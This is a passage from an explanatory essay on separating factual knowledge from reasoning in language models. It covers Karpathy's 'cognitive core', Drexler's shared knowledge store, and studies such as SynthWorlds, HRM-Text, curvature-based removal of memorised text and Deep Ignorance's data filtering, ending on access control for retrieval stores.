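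Source-level designs also give an auditor less detail. *Flex public 7B 1T*, Ai2's description of one of the released models, says that data owners can "receive attributions" when the model uses their data. The router's choices can show that the news module was active for a sentence, but not which article mattered or whether the module supplied a fact or only the style of a news report. The public expert is often active too. Removing the news module and repeating the question would show whether the answer depended on that module, and a natively unlearnable model allows the same check for a single article.

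KBLaM's attention scores identify particular facts that a person can read. A high score suggests that a fact influenced the answer but doesn't prove it, so an auditor would have to confirm it with the trace test. When Mixture-of-Memories copies an answer from an entry, the auditor doesn't need that test, because the software can log the entry and its recorded source. When the system rejects the closest entry, the trained networks produce the answer, and the auditor has no entry to read.

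## The proposal for a small reasoning model with all its knowledge outside

FlexOlmo and KBLaM add knowledge to a model that already has plenty of its own. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, instead wants to remove most of a model's knowledge and have it look things up. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on internet text gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems, and that these two effects are unrelated. He wants to keep the methods and delete most of the facts, and he calls what would remain the *cognitive core*.

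Karpathy guessed that a good core would need about a billion weights, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models. Patel thought it might need far fewer.

### Reasons for building one

The most obvious reason is cost. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that a large model asked which email in an inbox matters most still computes with weights that store the plot of a Japanese cartoon series. A model of 3 billion weights or fewer could run on a phone all day for almost nothing.

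Small models have also improved quickly. Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with about 175 billion weights, scored around 44% on MMLU's exam questions, while a Gemma model 58 times smaller scores around 65%. One likely cause is *distillation*, which trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every next token. When the next word in the training text is "five", ordinary training penalises a prediction of "5" as heavily as one of "sausage". The larger model's probabilities show that "5" is nearly right, so the small model learns more from each example.

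Karpathy also suspects that memorised facts get in the way of thinking. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person could do. People have to look for general patterns because their memories are poor, which Karpathy considers an advantage. He thinks agents with less memory might cope better with problems unlike anything on the internet. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments in which models gave less accurate answers when a passage contradicted what they had learned.

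Text in the context window is also more exact than knowledge in the weights. Patel estimates that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits per token of its training text but 320 kilobytes per token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage, not usable information. Karpathy describes the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the context window as working memory.

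A core should be easier to keep up to date, since its weights would hold few facts that could go stale or override a corrected handbook. It would also be easier to inspect, because a model that has to fetch a fact before using it leaves a record that people can read.

To build a core, Karpathy would start by filtering the training text. A random page from a typical collection is mostly rubbish, such as strings of stock symbols, and he thinks large models use most of their capacity to compress it. Existing models could help cut the collection down to the parts useful for learning to think. The core would then probably learn by distillation from a much larger model.

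### Drexler's shared store

Drexler had already proposed a store that such a model could use in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). People accumulate knowledge by writing things down for others to read and correct. Drexler argued that the language models of the time could learn from text but could not write anything reliable enough to add to it, and that machines should therefore build a shared body of knowledge that they can all read, extend and revise.

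Each entry would be a graph rather than a sentence. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and each point would hold an embedding instead of a word. The entry for the rule that Hospital B gives 7 mg/kg of gentamicin might have points for the hospital, the drug and the dose, and links for how they are related. Drexler calls these entries *quasilinguistic neural representations*. An embedding can represent any word, as well as things that are hard to put into words, such as a particular image. The full report, *QNRs*, describes collections of such entries that would work both as a literature and as an associative memory, in which a system finds entries by their meaning.

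Drexler expected lower costs, larger scale, greater reliability and easier interpretation. The scale was realistic even then. GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion words, and Google's translation service was already processing more than 30 trillion words a year, so translating all of GPT-3's training text into the new form would have added about 1% to a workload of that size.

The claim about interpretation is less convincing. These entries can express more than language because they need not correspond to words, but a pharmacist can check "7 mg/kg" and not an embedding. Even a readable store doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the whole system. Training rewards good answers, so a network may keep useful knowledge in any part that is free to hold it, as Co-LMLM did with some of the facts its annotators missed.

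### What a model must know before it can look things up

The main objection to a cognitive core is that reasoning may depend on knowledge. People learn a method from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely. Goedecke suggests that a model's examples may be "load-bearing", so removing them would remove the method too. Broad concepts may also need many weights. Anthropic's researchers found that a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, whereas a large one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

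Looking things up also takes knowledge. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant for a treatment plan and mentions that the patient has kidney disease. The assistant will search for a reduced dose only if it has already learned that kidney function can affect dosing. It also needs knowledge to check what it finds. If someone has mistyped the gentamicin dose as 50 mg/kg, the assistant can flag the figure only if it has learned the usual dose, and otherwise can only copy it.

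The memorized figure of 5 mg/kg that leads a model to flag 50 may also lead it to flag Hospital B's correct figure of 7. Vaguer knowledge might work better. A model that had learned only that first doses of this drug are normally below 10 mg/kg would reject 50 and accept 7.

Karpathy's reply concedes much of the objection. He told Patel that a core should have "some knowledge", because a model that looked up everything could not think in its head. The core would learn a basic curriculum and nothing esoteric, and it would recognise when it didn't know something. The disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge has to stay in the model. Goedecke expects a lot, and doubts that the most useful models will ever be brilliant reasoners with almost no general knowledge.

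The hardest part of this plan may be getting the model to recognise when it doesn't know something. The models that Phukan and colleagues tested often failed because they never searched.

### The same questions in an invented world

If models need memorised facts to reason, they should do worse in a world where those facts are useless. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made such a world by renaming things in the real one. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model turn them into about 6,300 encyclopedia pages. Each page has a real version and an invented one, with the same sentences but different names and dates. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. The new names are consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, its university becomes the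 University of Metrovale.

A question therefore takes the same steps in both worlds. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" requires finding the city, Vancouver, and then George Vancouver. In the invented world, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis. The researchers define a model's *knowledge advantage* as

*knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world*

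They wrote 1,200 questions that take two to four steps to answer, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and almost 0 on questions about the invented one, so the real world's advantage was about 20 points.

A single search before answering raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between reasoning and searching, the gap was narrower than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini. Roughly three-quarters of the gap remained for GPT-5-mini and roughly half for Gemini.

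The gap disappeared when the researchers gave the models the right pages mixed with irrelevant ones, ten in all. Some models did better in the invented world, probably because they had no memorised facts to distract them. So the models could reason well about people and places they had never heard of, which supports Karpathy. But the results also support the critics on searching, because the search program, which itself relied on GPT-5-mini, retrieved fewer of the right pages in the invented world.

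Gu and colleagues also tested more directly whether models could choose where to look. An agent had to get from one page to another, such as from Geoffrey Hinton's to Ryan Reynolds's, by following links in at most 30 steps. When the agents could see only the links, GPT-5-mini and two Kimi K2 models succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in the real world. Letting the agents read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini, but didn't close it.

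The agents' written reasoning suggests why. One agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area noted that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the agents had only the links to guide them, GPT-5-mini used outside knowledge like this in 48% of its steps in the real world and Gemini in 60%, but they had no such knowledge of the invented world.

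All six models in the study had already memorized many facts when they learned to search. A model trained without those facts might develop better search habits, but nobody has tested that. The invented world also kept general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The experiment therefore removed the kind of knowledge that Karpathy wants to delete and kept the basic curriculum.

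### A small model that is good at mathematics

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size Karpathy has in mind. It has 1 billion weights, and they trained it on 40 billion distinct tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 GPUs and cost about $1,500.

The table compares it with larger open models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH is harder, and MMLU needs more factual knowledge.

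| Model | Weights | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0.06 trillion | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |

HRM-Text is the best of these at mathematics but only third on MMLU, as one would expect of a model stronger on reasoning than on facts.

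The model's network has two modules that run repeatedly before each token, with the fast module taking three steps for every step of the slow one. But the training method seems to have mattered more than this design. The model learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, and was trained to predict only the response. It could also read the whole instruction at once instead of from left to right. An ordinary network of the same size scored 48.4 on GSM8K with standard training on these pairs and 75.1 with the new method. Replacing it with the two-module network added another 9 points.

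Wang and colleagues say their results suggest "a direction for partially decoupling" factual coverage from reasoning, but add that broad factual knowledge still depends on a model's size and the range of its training text. HRM-Text has no retrieval, but they propose connecting a similar model to a document store or to a learned memory such as Engram.

Caution is right because HRM-Text has factual knowledge of its own. Its training text came from a collection that included 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, and a score of 60.7 on MMLU requires knowing a fair number of facts. The collection also contained a lot of worked mathematics. GSM8K problems normally state every figure the model needs, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model would know what to look up.

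### Removing memorised text from a trained model

Karpathy's plan to delete the memory and keep the thinking assumes the two can be separated in a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in OLMo 2, an already trained model with 7 billion weights.

Their method relies on *curvature*, which measures how steeply the model's loss rises when a few weights change slightly. If the model uses those weights for a lot of text, its average loss rises steeply. If the weights only help it recite one memorised passage, its loss on that passage jumps but the average hardly moves. Parts of the network with low average curvature are therefore probably used for few texts.

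To find them, the researchers split a table of weights *W* into components:

*W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ · μⱼ*

Here *vⱼ* is a pattern in the numbers that enter the table, *uᵢ* is a pattern in the numbers that leave it, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between them. *μⱼ* measures how strongly the incoming pattern occurs in ordinary text, and *λᵢ* measures how much the outgoing pattern affects the loss. Suppose the two values of *λ* are 4 and 1, and the two values of *μ* are 3 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, so in this example they would keep the first and delete the other three. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.

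| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Most of these results are encouraging for the idea of a cognitive core. The model lost nearly all its ability to recite text, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a document. Reading comprehension had also declined little when Cheng and colleagues disconnected Engram's table.

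The exception is mathematics, which the edit damaged more than it damaged factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same working as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know why. The model may have memorised common sums, or exact calculation may need specialised parts of the network that are used for few texts. An assistant that has to multiply 5 mg/kg by 70 kg could use a calculator, so this loss would be easy to make up for.

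The facts that disappeared were mostly obscure. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. Karpathy wants roughly this division between a basic curriculum and esoteric knowledge. But the model could still answer most of the factual questions it had answered before, and the researchers don't claim to have removed memories completely. Further training might bring some of them back.

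### Labelling each step as memory or reasoning

Knowledge and reasoning are easier to separate in a model's written answer than in its weights. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o answer questions step by step and mark each step as recalling a fact or reasoning about one. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers to write the right label before each step.

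A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights averaged 82.3% over three sets of questions after this training. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, it averaged 79.8%, so meaningful labels helped a little. The difference was larger for an older Llama 2 model, which averaged 73.4% with meaningful labels and 66.8% with shuffled ones. According to another model that checked the steps, 89% to 94% of those labelled as memory involved facts, but only 71% to 78% of those labelled as reasoning involved reasoning.

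GPT-4o also sorted the Llama 3.1 model's wrong answers by cause and attributed more than three-quarters of them to reasoning. If that sorting is right, better facts would not help much, but it is debatable. One question was where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer was a bank. Jin and colleagues call the model's mistake a failure of reasoning, but it could just as well be a failure to know that banks use these doors for security. They acknowledge that the steps of more complicated questions may not divide neatly into knowledge and reasoning.

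The labels do not move any knowledge out of the model, since every recalled fact still comes from the weights. But they could help someone build a core, because each step labelled as memory marks a place where the model could look up the fact in a store.

### Controlling who can read the store

Some of the best evidence that a model can use facts it never learned comes from safety research. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models openly without giving users knowledge that might help them cause biological harm. They filtered text on the subject out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked the knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The filtering also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as earlier safeguards had.

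This is encouraging for Karpathy's proposal, since leaving one subject out of training didn't noticeably damage the rest. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in their context, for example through a search tool. A hospital would want this ability in an assistant that wasn't trained on its handbook. For a dangerous subject, though, leaving it out of training offers little protection if the model can read about it elsewhere, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need several layers of defence.

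One of those layers has to be control over the store. An operator can leave hazardous material out of it, have the search software check a user's permissions before it returns an entry, and keep a log of requests. The same measures would protect patients' records at the hospital, but they work only while the operator runs both the model and the store. Anyone with a copy of the weights can connect them to a different collection of documents, and a core small enough to run on a phone would be very easy to copy.
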